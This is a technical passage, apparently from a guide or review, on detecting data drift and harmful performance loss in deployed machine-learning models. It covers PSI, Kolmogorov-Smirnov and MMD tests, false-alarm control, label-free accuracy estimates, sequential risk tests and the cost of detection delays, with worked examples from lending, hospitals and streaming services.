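The reference window determines which changes the alarm can detect. Suppose the share of applicants over 60 rises by one percentage point a month. If the lender compares each month with the one before, the difference is always one point. If it compares each month with the original training data, the difference reaches 24 points after two years. But a fixed reference triggers an alarm every summer if summer applicants always differ from the rest, and it keeps triggering alarms about a change the team has already investigated and accepted.

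A month-long live window is less affected by random variation than a day-long one, but a fault that began yesterday affects only a small part of its data.

### The population stability index

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check credit models before repayment outcomes are known, and du Pisanie and colleagues describe it as something of an industry standard. It divides a feature's values into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

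PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p/q)

Here q is a bin's share of the reference cases and p is its share of the live cases. Suppose a lender divides applicants into four income bands, each with a quarter of the reference cases, and the live shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

| Income band | Reference share q | Live share p | (p − q) × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.071 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
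| Third | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.137 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.228 |

This value would raise an alarm at the common threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.25, which is also common. Neither threshold is based on the consequences of a wrong prediction or on any property of the model, and du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically.

Fixed thresholds also don't account for the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, the live shares will differ from the reference shares by chance, with larger differences when there are fewer cases. With four equal bins and 30 live cases, chance alone pushes the index above about 0.26 in one test out of 20, so a value of 0.228 is weak evidence of a change. With 1,000 live cases, the corresponding level is 0.008, and 0.228 is overwhelming evidence. A team can find this level for its own bins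 by repeatedly drawing samples from the reference shares, each with as many cases as the live data, calculating the index for each sample, and taking the value that only 5% of them exceed.

In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran several drift detectors for 30 simulated days on census data whose distribution never changed, so every alarm was false. With 50 cases a day, the population stability index (PSI) at a threshold of 0.2 raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 cases it did so on 29 days, with 200 on an average of 1.6, and with 300 on none. The experiment was small and used only one dataset, but the result for 50 cases matches theory. With ten bins, chance alone takes the PSI for one feature above 0.2 about a third of the time, so with the dataset's 14 features, at least one would be expected to exceed the threshold on almost every day.

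### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on a numerical feature without dividing it into bins. For every value x, it finds the share of cases at or below x in each window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max |F_live(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the income example, 25%, 50% and 75% of reference cases fall below the three boundaries between bands, compared with 40%, 70% and 90% of live cases. The gaps are 15, 20 and 15 percentage points, so D is at least 0.20.

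The threshold for the KS test depends on the number of cases. If the reference window is much larger than the live window of n cases, D exceeds 1.36/√n by chance alone about 5% of the time. This threshold is 0.25 for 30 cases and 0.14 for 100, so a gap of 0.20 raises an alarm with 100 cases but not with 30.

This keeps the false alarm rate steady, but with a lot of data the test becomes sensitive to changes that are too small to matter. The table shows the values that chance exceeds once in 20 tests:

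| Live cases | PSI with ten equal bins | Largest gap in the KS test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 | 0.043 |
| 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.014 |

A lender with 10,000 applications a day could therefore get a KS alarm because the share of applicants below some income has changed by 1.5 percentage points. The alarm would be statistically sound but probably useless. A team with this much data can require a change to be both statistically significant and above a minimum size before it triggers an alarm.

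### Maximum mean discrepancy

PSI and the KS test usually compare one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in the relationship between features. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old and half are young. Last year the old patients got a low dose of a drug and the young ones a high dose, and this year the doses are swapped. The shares of old patients and high doses are both still 50%, so both statistics are zero for both features.

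Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It uses a kernel, a function that equals 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. The usual kernel, which Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, also use, is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the cases and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is then

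MMD² = average k for two reference cases + average k for two live cases − 2 × average k for one of each

If both windows come from the same distribution, a live case is on average as similar to a reference case as to another live case, and the terms cancel.

In the hospital example, let old age and a high dose each count as 1, youth and a low dose as 0, and let 2σ² = 1. Two patients from the same year are identical half the time and otherwise differ in both features, so their average similarity is (1 + e⁻²)/2 = 0.568. Two patients from different years always differ in exactly one feature, so their similarity is e⁻¹ = 0.368. This gives

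MMD² = 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40

MMD has no standard threshold, so the team mixes the cases from both windows, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this perhaps a hundred times or more. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the test raises an alarm.

The calculation compares every case with every other, so doubling the window quadruples the number of comparisons. Tan and colleagues at American Express instead calculate MMD on small batches. Dividing windows of 5,000 cases into 50 batches of 100 requires only 2% as many comparisons. A standard test on the batch results replaces the random splits. In their simulations, batching detected more shifts than the full method in the same computing time.

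MMD can also perform worse than a simple test. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years and left the other features unchanged, the KS test detected the strongest shift on up to 90% of days, while MMD with its default settings almost never detected it. One probable reason is that MMD combines all the features into a single distance, so a change in one of them has little effect on the total.

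### What input statistics miss

As explained earlier, input statistics cannot detect pure concept drift. Suppose the lender's applicants stay exactly as they were, but a downturn hits an industry that employs a quarter of them. For those applicants, the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Its overall accuracy is now

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%

The PSI is still zero for every feature, and so are the KS and MMD statistics if we ignore chance variation. Monitoring the predictions doesn't help either, because the same inputs give the same predictions, so the lender will find out when those customers stop paying.

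Inputs can also drift when the underlying risk hasn't changed. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for marketing purposes, which adds an enquiry to everyone's record. This shift triggers a drift alarm, but nobody has become more likely to default. The alarm is useful because the model now overstates people's risk, but the index alone can't be used to tell this shift from the arrival of riskier customers, so someone has to investigate the cause.

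### Testing many features every day

A team that monitors 200 features and tests each one daily at the 5% level should expect

200 × 0.05 = 10

false alarms a day, even if nothing ever changes. If the features were independent, the chance of a day without any would be 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one day in 78 years. At 15 minutes each, checking ten alarms takes two and a half hours a day.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at the 0.025% level, and the chance of one or more false alarms on a given day is at most 5%. Over a year, that still allows up to about 18 days with a false alarm. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 live cases and a much larger reference window, the gap needed for a KS alarm rises from 0.043 to 0.067. To detect a gap of 0.043, the team would need about 2.4 times as many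 live cases.

Singh's detailed results do not support the claim that the correction greatly reduced false alarms. The counts are identical with and without the correction for every detector and number of cases. A single test at the 5% level would give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but Singh counted at most 0.6, so the tests probably did not run at the stated level. The argument for the correction therefore depends on the arithmetic rather than on these results.

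Testing fewer features also reduces false alarms. A model may barely use many of its 200 inputs, and a shift in one of those can hardly affect its predictions. The team can check these minor inputs only for missing values and run distribution tests on the inputs that most affect the predictions.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

The pandemic gave researchers a natural experiment in data drift because they knew when and why the data changed. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. Their model was built to detect 14 findings, such as an enlarged heart. In March 2020, it was obvious to radiologists that previously uncommon lung patterns had quickly become frequent and that patients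 with other illnesses were staying away.

An X-ray has too many pixels to compare directly, so Kore and colleagues first reduced each image to 512 numbers with a second neural network. They added the model's own 14 outputs and ran an MMD test on the combined list. Each test compared 500 images from one period with 500 from an earlier period, with a 30-day gap between the two.

The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with some delay. The model's AUROC stayed about the same throughout. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with a finding than to a random image without it. Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, so some alarms may be due to chance, but the main signal is unlikely to be, given its timing.

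The result may mean that drift tests provide an early warning that performance figures miss, and there is some support for this. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so a stable AUROC does not show how well the model handled the new disease. AUROC also measures only how the model ranks images, so it can stay the same while the model's alerts become less reliable. Suppose a model detects 90% of patients with a condition and correctly clears 90% of those without it. If the share of patients with the condition falls from 20% to 5%, the share of alerts that are correct falls from 69% to 32%, with no change in AUROC.

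The other reading is that the test raised an alarm when no harm had occurred. The model was as good as before at what it was built to do, and a team that took it offline would have lost a working tool during a pandemic. Other measures that Kore and colleagues tried do not clearly contradict this. When they simulated a shift towards one hospital site, the overall scores, including the share of alerts that were correct, changed by less than 3%, though the scores for individual findings changed more. The hospital would also have learned little from the alarm, since its radiologists could already see the change.

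The second reading fits the measured results better, because the study shows that the test can detect a large change in inputs but not that its alarms predict errors. Kore and colleagues say that drift detection is not necessary for safety if perfect labels arrive on time and performance has not changed. They see more value in it when labels are late or expensive, because the hospital can use an alarm to decide when to pay for a new round of labelling.

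Drift detection can also show that a performance figure is out of date. Suppose a hospital checks its model every month on 90 men and 10 women, because 90% of its patients are men. The model is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, so the measured error rate is 9.2%. If the share of women among the patients rises to 90%, the true error rate rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. An alarm that detects the change in the mix of patients lets the hospital know that it needs to change its sample.

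The study also shows how much data image tests can need. In a separate experiment, Kore and colleagues simulated a rise in the share of male patients by replacing part of the live sample with images of men. With 4,000 images in each window, the test detected the shift when they had replaced 40% of the sample, but with 500 it missed even the largest shift they tried. COVID-19 presumably changed the images much more, which would explain why 500 were enough to detect it.

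If half the usual patients are men, replacing 40% of the sample with men raises their share to 70%. Counting the men in the patient records would usually reveal that change with only 100 patients in each window. When the records contain the feature of interest, counting it is far more sensitive than trying to detect the change from images. The hospitals in the study take about a month to collect the 4,000 images, but a clinic that takes 20 X-rays a day would need 200 days.

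Sensitivity also varied between groups of patients. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients over 65. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. A hospital that relied on this test would be slower to notice a change among its older patients.

### How well drift scores track performance

Larger drift scores do not reliably mean more errors, so teams cannot choose what to respond to by score alone. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, cite earlier work that found only a weak correlation between drift measures and loss of performance. They point out that a failed database operation can wipe out a whole group of inputs with little effect on the model, while a short delay in updating one important input can do serious damage.

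Their experiment shows why the size of a shift is a poor guide. They trained a model to predict which users of a music-streaming service would cancel, then lowered the users' recorded activity in two ways. In the first, more users really were inactive, and in the second, a simulated fault recorded zero activity for a random half of the users. A drift test on activity would raise an alarm in both cases.

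The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that are correct with the share of cancellations it catches, changed by 0.12 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. With both changes at once, the input shifted further but the score changed by only 0.06, probably because the two effects partly offset each other.

The two causes also need different responses. The lender or streaming service may need to retrain its model for a new population, while a broken data feed needs repair. AWS recommends pipelines that can retrain a model automatically once drift exceeds a critical threshold. If a broken feed caused the drift, retraining would use the faulty data, so the pipeline should check data quality first.

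In contrast, *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) reports correlations of 0.82 and 0.76 between data-quality scores and two measures of model performance. However, these are the highest figures among several settings in a single system, and data quality is not the same as drift. Missing or corrupted values are more likely to hurt a model than a new mix of valid values.

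Judging a drift detector by the accuracy of the model it protects can also mislead. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) reports experiments in which the system rebuilt its model after every alarm. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed drifts, but also with more false alarms. If rebuilding has no downside, as may be the case in an experiment with plentiful labels, a detector that goes off constantly can look excellent, but it would suit a hospital that has to validate every new model much less well.

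Tests in real use could settle how much drift alarms help, but few exist. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 describe offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in production. For now, a drift alarm is better treated as a reason to check performance than as evidence that performance has fallen. A later section covers ways to estimate the drop in performance with few or no labels.

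### What practitioners find hard

Rao and colleagues' NIST report on monitoring, published in March 2026, collected problems from people who do monitoring. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reports more than 250 participants, although the attendance figures it lists add up to 216. The participants came from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Two reviewers sorted their remarks, together with extracts from 87 papers, into themes.

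The report is a good guide to which problems exist, but not to how common they are. NIST invited the participants to the two smaller workshops for their expertise. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. The report also focuses on generative AI, although many of the problems apply equally to a loan model.

One difficulty participants described was a lack of labels, meaning reliable correct answers against which to measure a system in use. In Naveed and colleagues' 2025 review of 136 studies, industry sources cited scarce labels as a reason for their work nearly three times as often as academic sources did. The reviewers suggest that academic papers often assume labels are available.

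Participants also asked how to establish a baseline and how far to let a system depart from it before acting. The drift statistics above do not determine either. The 2025 review lists several methods that require engineers to set thresholds by hand. One workshop participant added that it was unclear what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly.

Logs are often scattered across many machines and companies. If a loan application passes through a website, a credit bureau, a database and a model, each may keep its own log with its own identifiers and clock. An engineer tracing one bad decision has to match up the logs. Outside suppliers make this harder because customers may not be able to see inside the suppliers' systems.

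Monitoring is also expensive, especially when people have to review outputs. Participants said that the expense may lead some organisations to avoid monitoring, and that experts who can run it are hard to hire. Organisations without such experts may also be the least able to decide what to measure.

Privacy limits what a team can record. Detailed logs make faults easier to trace, but they may contain medical or financial information. Removing names is not always enough, because timestamps and a record of someone's activities can still identify them. Keeping only daily totals protects people better, but the team then cannot find out which patients a fault affected.

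### Alert fatigue

Engineers who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them. In interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), the data problem that machine-learning engineers raised most often was alerts that went off while the model was performing adequately. One engineer described people "getting bombed with these alerts". Some teams silenced the alerts and so could miss a real fall in performance.

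The fatigue usually set in when engineers were on call, responsible for the systems for a week or two at a time. To decide which alerts to act on, an engineer has to know the particular model and its data, and a newcomer to the rota may not. According to an engineer quoted in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), a later version of the study, on-call engineers "freak out in the first 2 rotations".

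One company was building a second model to decide which alerts to show, based on how often engineers had acted on alerts of the same type. This could save a lot of time, but it works only if the engineers ignored the right alerts. If they dismissed a useful type of alert because they were tired, the model would learn to hide it, and nobody would see the cases that might correct the mistake. A team can reduce this risk by investigating a small random sample of the hidden alerts.

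It is safer to prevent excess false alarms. A team can run an alarm on several months of past data from a period when the model worked well, count how often it would have gone off, and raise the threshold until the engineers could investigate every alarm. If the lender's engineers have time for one false alarm a month, each of 200 daily tests can have a false alarm rate of about 1 in 6,000. The team should then add simulated faults to the same data to check which failures the alarm would still catch.

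## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones with few labels

A drift alarm shows that the inputs have changed. Before stopping or retraining a model, a team needs to know whether its error rate has risen by more than the tolerance. If plenty of labels arrive quickly, the team can count the errors. If few or none do, it can estimate the error rate from unlabelled cases by making an assumption about the shift, pay for labels and test for a rise, or combine the two methods.

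### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

Suppose a clinic's model diagnoses flu in every patient with a cough and in nobody else. Last year, 50 of every 100 patients had flu. Of these, 45 coughed, as did 10 of the 50 without flu, so the model was wrong for 15 patients. This year, 69 of every 100 patients cough, and the clinic has no test results yet. Two explanations fit the data equally well:

| What has stayed the same | Patients with flu | Model's errors |
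|---|---|---|
| How likely a patient with or without a cough is to have flu | 60 | 16 |
| How likely a patient with or without flu is to cough | 70 | 13 |

The first row shows covariate shift, and the second shows label shift, a change in how common each answer is while the distribution of inputs for each answer stays the same. The error rate has risen in one case and fallen in the other, and no amount of unlabelled data can show which shift occurred.

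Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even with perfect knowledge of the old cases and the new inputs, a method that must work for any classifier can determine the new accuracy only if its assumptions about the shift leave just one possible relation between input and answer. If a method could measure any classifier's accuracy without labels, the clinic could use it on two classifiers that differ only in their answer for coughing patients over 60. The difference in accuracy would show how many of those patients had flu. By repeating this for every kind of patient, the clinic could build the best possible model without testing anyone.

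*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) makes a weaker assumption than pure covariate shift or pure label shift, allowing the labels and a few features to change together. For example, more customers may leave a company in some states and fewer in others, while those who leave in a given state resemble those who left before. If the remaining features differ enough between groups, the new inputs determine the new error rate. On real datasets with natural shifts, the method reduced estimation error by up to 66% compared with standard methods. But a team cannot confirm the assumption without labels, and if the inputs have not changed, the method will estimate that accuracy has not changed either.

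### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy on live cases uses the model's own confidence. A model is calibrated if it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, and likewise at every other level. Suppose a calibrated model has 95% confidence in 600 live cases and 70% in another 400. It should get 570 + 280 = 850 of them right, so its estimated accuracy is 85%.

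This works only if the model is still calibrated on the live data. Garg and colleagues note that neural networks are usually miscalibrated after a shift, even if they were calibrated before it. Their own method, average thresholded confidence, instead assumes that the share of cases below a fixed confidence threshold will continue to match the error rate. If the model gets 10% of labelled validation cases wrong, the threshold is set at the confidence level that 10% of all validation cases fall below, say 62%. If 18% of live cases later fall below 62%, the estimated error rate is 18%. The low-confidence cases do not have to be the ones the model gets wrong.

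The method was more accurate than average confidence in most tests, but how well it worked depended on the shift:

| Live data | Average error of the estimate, using average confidence | Using thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Satellite images | 12.8 points | 2.7 points |
| Living things of kinds absent from training | 26.1 points | 11.4 points |
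| Objects of kinds absent from training | 29.9 points | 18.3 points |

A team with a tolerance of two percentage points could not rely on most of these estimates. They are least accurate on new kinds of cases, where a team most needs them. Like drift statistics, they also miss pure concept drift, because the model gives the same inputs the same confidence even when the correct labels have changed.

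### Monitoring disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. If they also agree on the live cases, the training data probably settle the answers there. If they disagree, some of them must be wrong, and the released model may be among them. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* uses this idea in a monitor called D3M, which works in three steps:

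1. **Train.** The team trains a network whose last layer produces a range of possible scores for each case instead of one fixed set. The released model answers according to the average, and random draws from the range supply alternative answers.
2. **Calibrate.** The team takes a random batch of held-out cases, say 50, and draws many sets of alternative answers. It records the largest share of the batch on which any set disagrees with the released model. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
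3. **Deploy.** The team calculates the same figure for 50 unlabelled live cases and raises an alarm if it is higher than, for example, 90% of the normal values.

If 90% of the normal values are below 24%, disagreement on 15 of the 50 live cases (30%) sets off the alarm. The team doesn't need the training data after release, which helps when privacy rules limit how long it can keep patient records.

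The table shows how often D3M detected shifts known to reduce accuracy, with a false alarm rate of at most 10%:

| Data | Change | 10 live cases | 20 live cases | 50 live cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | Different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | A new collection of similar images | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 lymph-node slides | Different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

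On the photographs, D3M detected the change more often than a drift test did. With 50 images, a test based on maximum mean discrepancy detected it 5% of the time. Detectron, an older disagreement method, did better than D3M in most of the tests, but it needs the training data and has to adjust a network for every check.

The heart disease figures are averages over ten runs that varied widely. With 50 cases, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, so a hospital that sets up the monitor once could get a detector much better or worse than the average in the table. The fall from 38% to 25% with more data is probably noise.

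The developers also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. When they trained the model on patients from before 2018 and ran it on later patients, its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older patients, performance fell and D3M detected the change. The other methods also detected this change, so the stronger evidence for D3M is the result for later patients, which suggests that it can ignore a harmless shift.

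The 10% false alarm rate applies to each check, so a hospital that checked a new batch every day would expect three false alarms in a 30-day month.

The proofs for D3M cover an idealised version and assume that the correct answer for each input does not change, so they do not apply to concept drift. They also show that the monitor misses one type of harmful shift. If the alternative models already disagree with the released model on old data as much as they do on new data, D3M detects the shift hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however many cases it processes. A more accurate released model makes this less likely, because fewer alternatives can match it on the old data.

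### Predicting which cases are wrong

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error from the inputs alone. Such predictions are often poor, and in tests on four datasets the second model explained less than 30% of the variation in error. But it only has to separate cases with large errors from the rest, so the team flags cases whose predicted error is above a threshold. They use labelled data to choose a threshold that keeps mistaken flags below 20% of all flags.

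After release, the monitor tracks the share of cases it flags and relies on a simple inequality:

share of cases with large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged by mistake

Suppose the second model flagged 10% of the labelled cases, 8% with large errors and 2% by mistake. It now flags 18% of live cases. If mistaken flags still make up at most 2% of cases, at least 16% of live cases have large errors, twice the 8% it found before. The monitor raises an alarm if there are enough cases to rule out chance.

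The false alarm guarantee depends on that assumption. Suppose the new customers look difficult but the first model handles them well. Mistaken flags might then rise to 10% of cases, leaving only 8% with large errors, and the alarm would be false. A team without labels cannot check the assumption. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that it always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in realistic tests.

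In their largest test, they trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 1% of them. The test counted any rise in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter.

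### Replaying the change on old cases

Another way to estimate current performance is to reproduce the change in old labeled cases. Leest and colleagues propose a method that does this, treating a change in the population separately from a fault in the data feed.

Suppose a music service's profile lookup has started to fail for half its users, while the share of users in Germany has risen from 30% to 60%. The team takes old cases with known outcomes, removes the profile from a random half, and fills the gaps the way the live system does. It then gives users in Germany a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and the others 0.4/0.7 ≈ 0.57, and runs the model.

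Suppose accuracy was 90% on the original old cases, and the team estimates that it is now 84%. The team then repeats the calculation with the profiles restored. If the result is 88%, repairing the lookup should recover about four of the six lost points, and the change in users accounts for the other two.

The experiment with falling user activity, described in the previous section, shows what happens if a team assumes the wrong cause. Leest and colleagues compared two existing methods with the assumption that performance had not changed. One reweights old cases, as for a change in population. The other matches live cases to old ones and copies their outcomes, as for a fault in the data. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1:

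| Real cause of the change | Assuming no change | Reweighting old cases | Copying old outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A fault recorded zero activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the cause it assumed. When both causes were present, assuming no change was more accurate than using either method. In further experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, reproducing both causes generally improved the estimates.

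The approach requires the live system to record enough to reveal the fault, such as whether each lookup succeeded. It also assumes that similar users behave as they did before. If users with unchanged habits start cancelling because a competitor has cut its prices, the old outcomes will be out of date, and so will the estimate.

### Testing a labelled sample

With labels, a team can drop the assumptions about the type of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compare two bounds and raise an alarm when

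L > U + ε

Here U is an upper bound on the error rate before release, L is a lower bound on the live error rate, and ε is the tolerance. The team calculates U once and updates L as labels arrive, even if late. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

The 5% covers the whole time the monitor runs, however often the team checks the results. This requires L to be always valid, meaning that the 2.5% is the chance that it is ever wrong. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only for one check, made after a number of cases fixed in advance. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas recalculated an ordinary bound with a 10% error allowance as new cases arrived, up to 1,000. The chance that it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%, while the chance for an always-valid bound stayed within 10%.

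The test also raises no alarm for changes that look serious but do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits, distorted the images in several ways, and tested for a ten-point rise in error. Only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although this distortion arguably looks the mildest to a person.

The labelled cases have to represent the cases the model handles after release. A lender, for example, sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it accepts, so it cannot use those outcomes to measure the model's errors on the applicants it rejects.

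The number of labels can be large. For an error rate measured on n cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

w = √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance that the bound is wrong. Suppose a model got 10% of 5,000 labelled cases wrong before release, the tolerance is two points, and the live error rate is now 15%. With δ = 0.025:

1. The baseline margin is √(3.69/10,000) = 1.9 points, so U is 11.9%.
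2. Adding the tolerance, L must exceed 13.9%.
3. The live margin must therefore be less than about 1.1 points, which takes 3.69/(2 × 0.0108²), or about 16,000 labels.

At 200 labels a week, that is about 80 weeks. Changing the size of the baseline sample or the live error rate makes a large difference:

| Baseline labels | Live error rate | Live labels needed | Weeks at 200 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
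| 5,000 | 15% | 16,000 | 80 |
| 20,000 | 15% | 4,400 | 22 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 500 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 13.5% | No number is enough | Never |

The extra 15,000 baseline labels in the second row reduce the number of live labels needed by more than 11,000 and shorten the wait by over a year. A team can collect the baseline labels before release, when nobody is relying on the model yet. The third row shows that larger rises are much easier to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves a similar result for a related method, whose expected detection delay varies inversely with the size of the rise.

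These figures are too low for an always-valid test with this kind of bound, because the formula holds only for a single check. A standard always-valid version would need about 20,000 labels in the first row instead of 16,000.

However, Hoeffding's inequality also allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs at an error rate of 50%. At 10% or 15%, the variance is about half that or less. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore recommend bounds that adapt to the variance in the data. A rough calculation suggests such bounds could reduce the requirement in the first row to about 3,000 labels, or 15 weeks, even with continuous checking.

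### What the false alarm guarantee leaves open

A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the false alarm guarantee. The last row of the table comes close to this. The error rate has risen by 3.5 points, well above the tolerance of two, but the new rate of 13.5% is below the 13.9% that L has to exceed, so the test will probably never detect the rise, and the guarantee will still hold.

A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm, because the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. Suppose the model runs for a year at 10% error, with 200 labels a week, and then jumps to 15%. The average would take another 35 weeks to pass 12%, even if the team knew every error rate exactly.

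As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at regular intervals and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This guarantees that the average time until a false alarm is at least 1/δ intervals. For weekly tests with δ = 5%, that is only 20 weeks. To guarantee an average of ten years, the team would have to reduce δ to about 0.2%, and each alarm would then require more labels.

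Some theorems also limit how often a monitor misses a harmful shift. The theorem for D3M does this if the shift is large enough, there are enough live cases, and the correct answers have not changed. But none of these theorems limits the harm the system does, which depends on how many cases it handles, how serious each error is, and how quickly someone responds. A monitor can therefore meet its guarantees even if the system makes thousands of harmful errors before the alarm.

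### Adding labels made by a model

If true labels are scarce, a team can use substitutes. Dolin and colleagues give the example of readmission within 30 days in place of an outcome at 90 days. They warn that substitutes can be noisy and may become less reliable over time.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct a larger number made by another model. Their estimate of the error rate is

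error rate by model-made labels on the unlabelled cases + (true error rate − error rate by model-made labels, both on the labelled cases)

Suppose people label 200 cases, and a model labels those cases and another 3,000. Based on the model's labels, the system's error rate is 12% on the 3,000 cases and 11% on the 200. But the true rate on the 200 is 14%, three points higher than the model's labels indicate. Adding those three points to the 12% gives an estimate of 15%.

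The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the model-made labels are, so their quality affects only its precision. If human and model-made labels lead to different verdicts on the system's answer in only 5% of cases, the estimate in this example is about as precise as one from 430 human labels. If the verdicts often differ, the correction is itself imprecise, and adding the model-made labels can make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply both terms based on model-made labels by a weight, set from earlier data, that shrinks towards zero when those labels are uninformative.

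The sequential test uses this estimate in place of the ordinary error rate. The false alarm guarantee still holds, with no assumption about the quality of the labelling model. This is a major advantage over the label-free monitors, whose guarantees depend on assumptions that a team cannot check.

The measured gains were modest. In each experiment, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at every step. In the first, an image classifier received gradually noisier images, and its error rate passed the tolerance at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A label-free monitor raised no alarm during the experiment. In a test with a question-answering language model, the error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

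Better labelling models helped more. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. All these results allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm. A hospital that wanted to limit that chance to 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

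## Working out how late an alarm comes and what the delay costs

The harm from a failure after release depends on how many wrong decisions the system makes before someone stops it. A team can estimate that number in advance by adding up the delays.

### The delay calculation

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them wrong. One morning its error rate jumps to 5%, which adds 30 errors a day. Four steps follow:

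| Step | Days taken | Days since the failure began |
|---|---|---|
| The first labels for the bad decisions arrive | 30 | 30 |
| Enough labels accumulate to raise an alarm | 14 | 44 |
| The team sees the alarm at its next weekly review | 7 | 51 |
| The team finds the cause and rolls back | 9 | 60 |

The detection delay is 44 days, and the response takes another 16. The cost in errors is

decisions per day × rise in error rate × days = 1,000 × 0.03 × 60 = 1,800

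On day 60, labels have arrived only for decisions from the first 30 days, so about half of these 1,800 errors are still undetected. Complaints may keep arriving for a month after the rollback.

The 14 days are about right for a team that checks 20 decisions a day. If it had labels for all 1,000, the jump from 20 errors a day to 50 would stand out within a day. The table shows what this and other changes would save:

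| Change | Days to rollback | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1,800 |
| Review alarms daily | 54 | 1,620 |
| Rehearse the rollback so that it takes one day | 52 | 1,560 |
| Label every decision | 47 | 1,410 |
| Use a substitute label that arrives after 5 days | 35 | 1,050 |
| All four | 8 | 240 |

Daily reviews and a rehearsed rollback together save 14 days, one more than labelling every decision, and probably for much less money.

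Smaller failures can do nearly as much harm because they take longer to detect. If the error rate rises only to 2.5%, the system makes 5 extra errors a day, but a team checking 20 decisions a day would need roughly 260 days to notice. By the time the team rolled it back, the system would have made about 1,500 extra errors.

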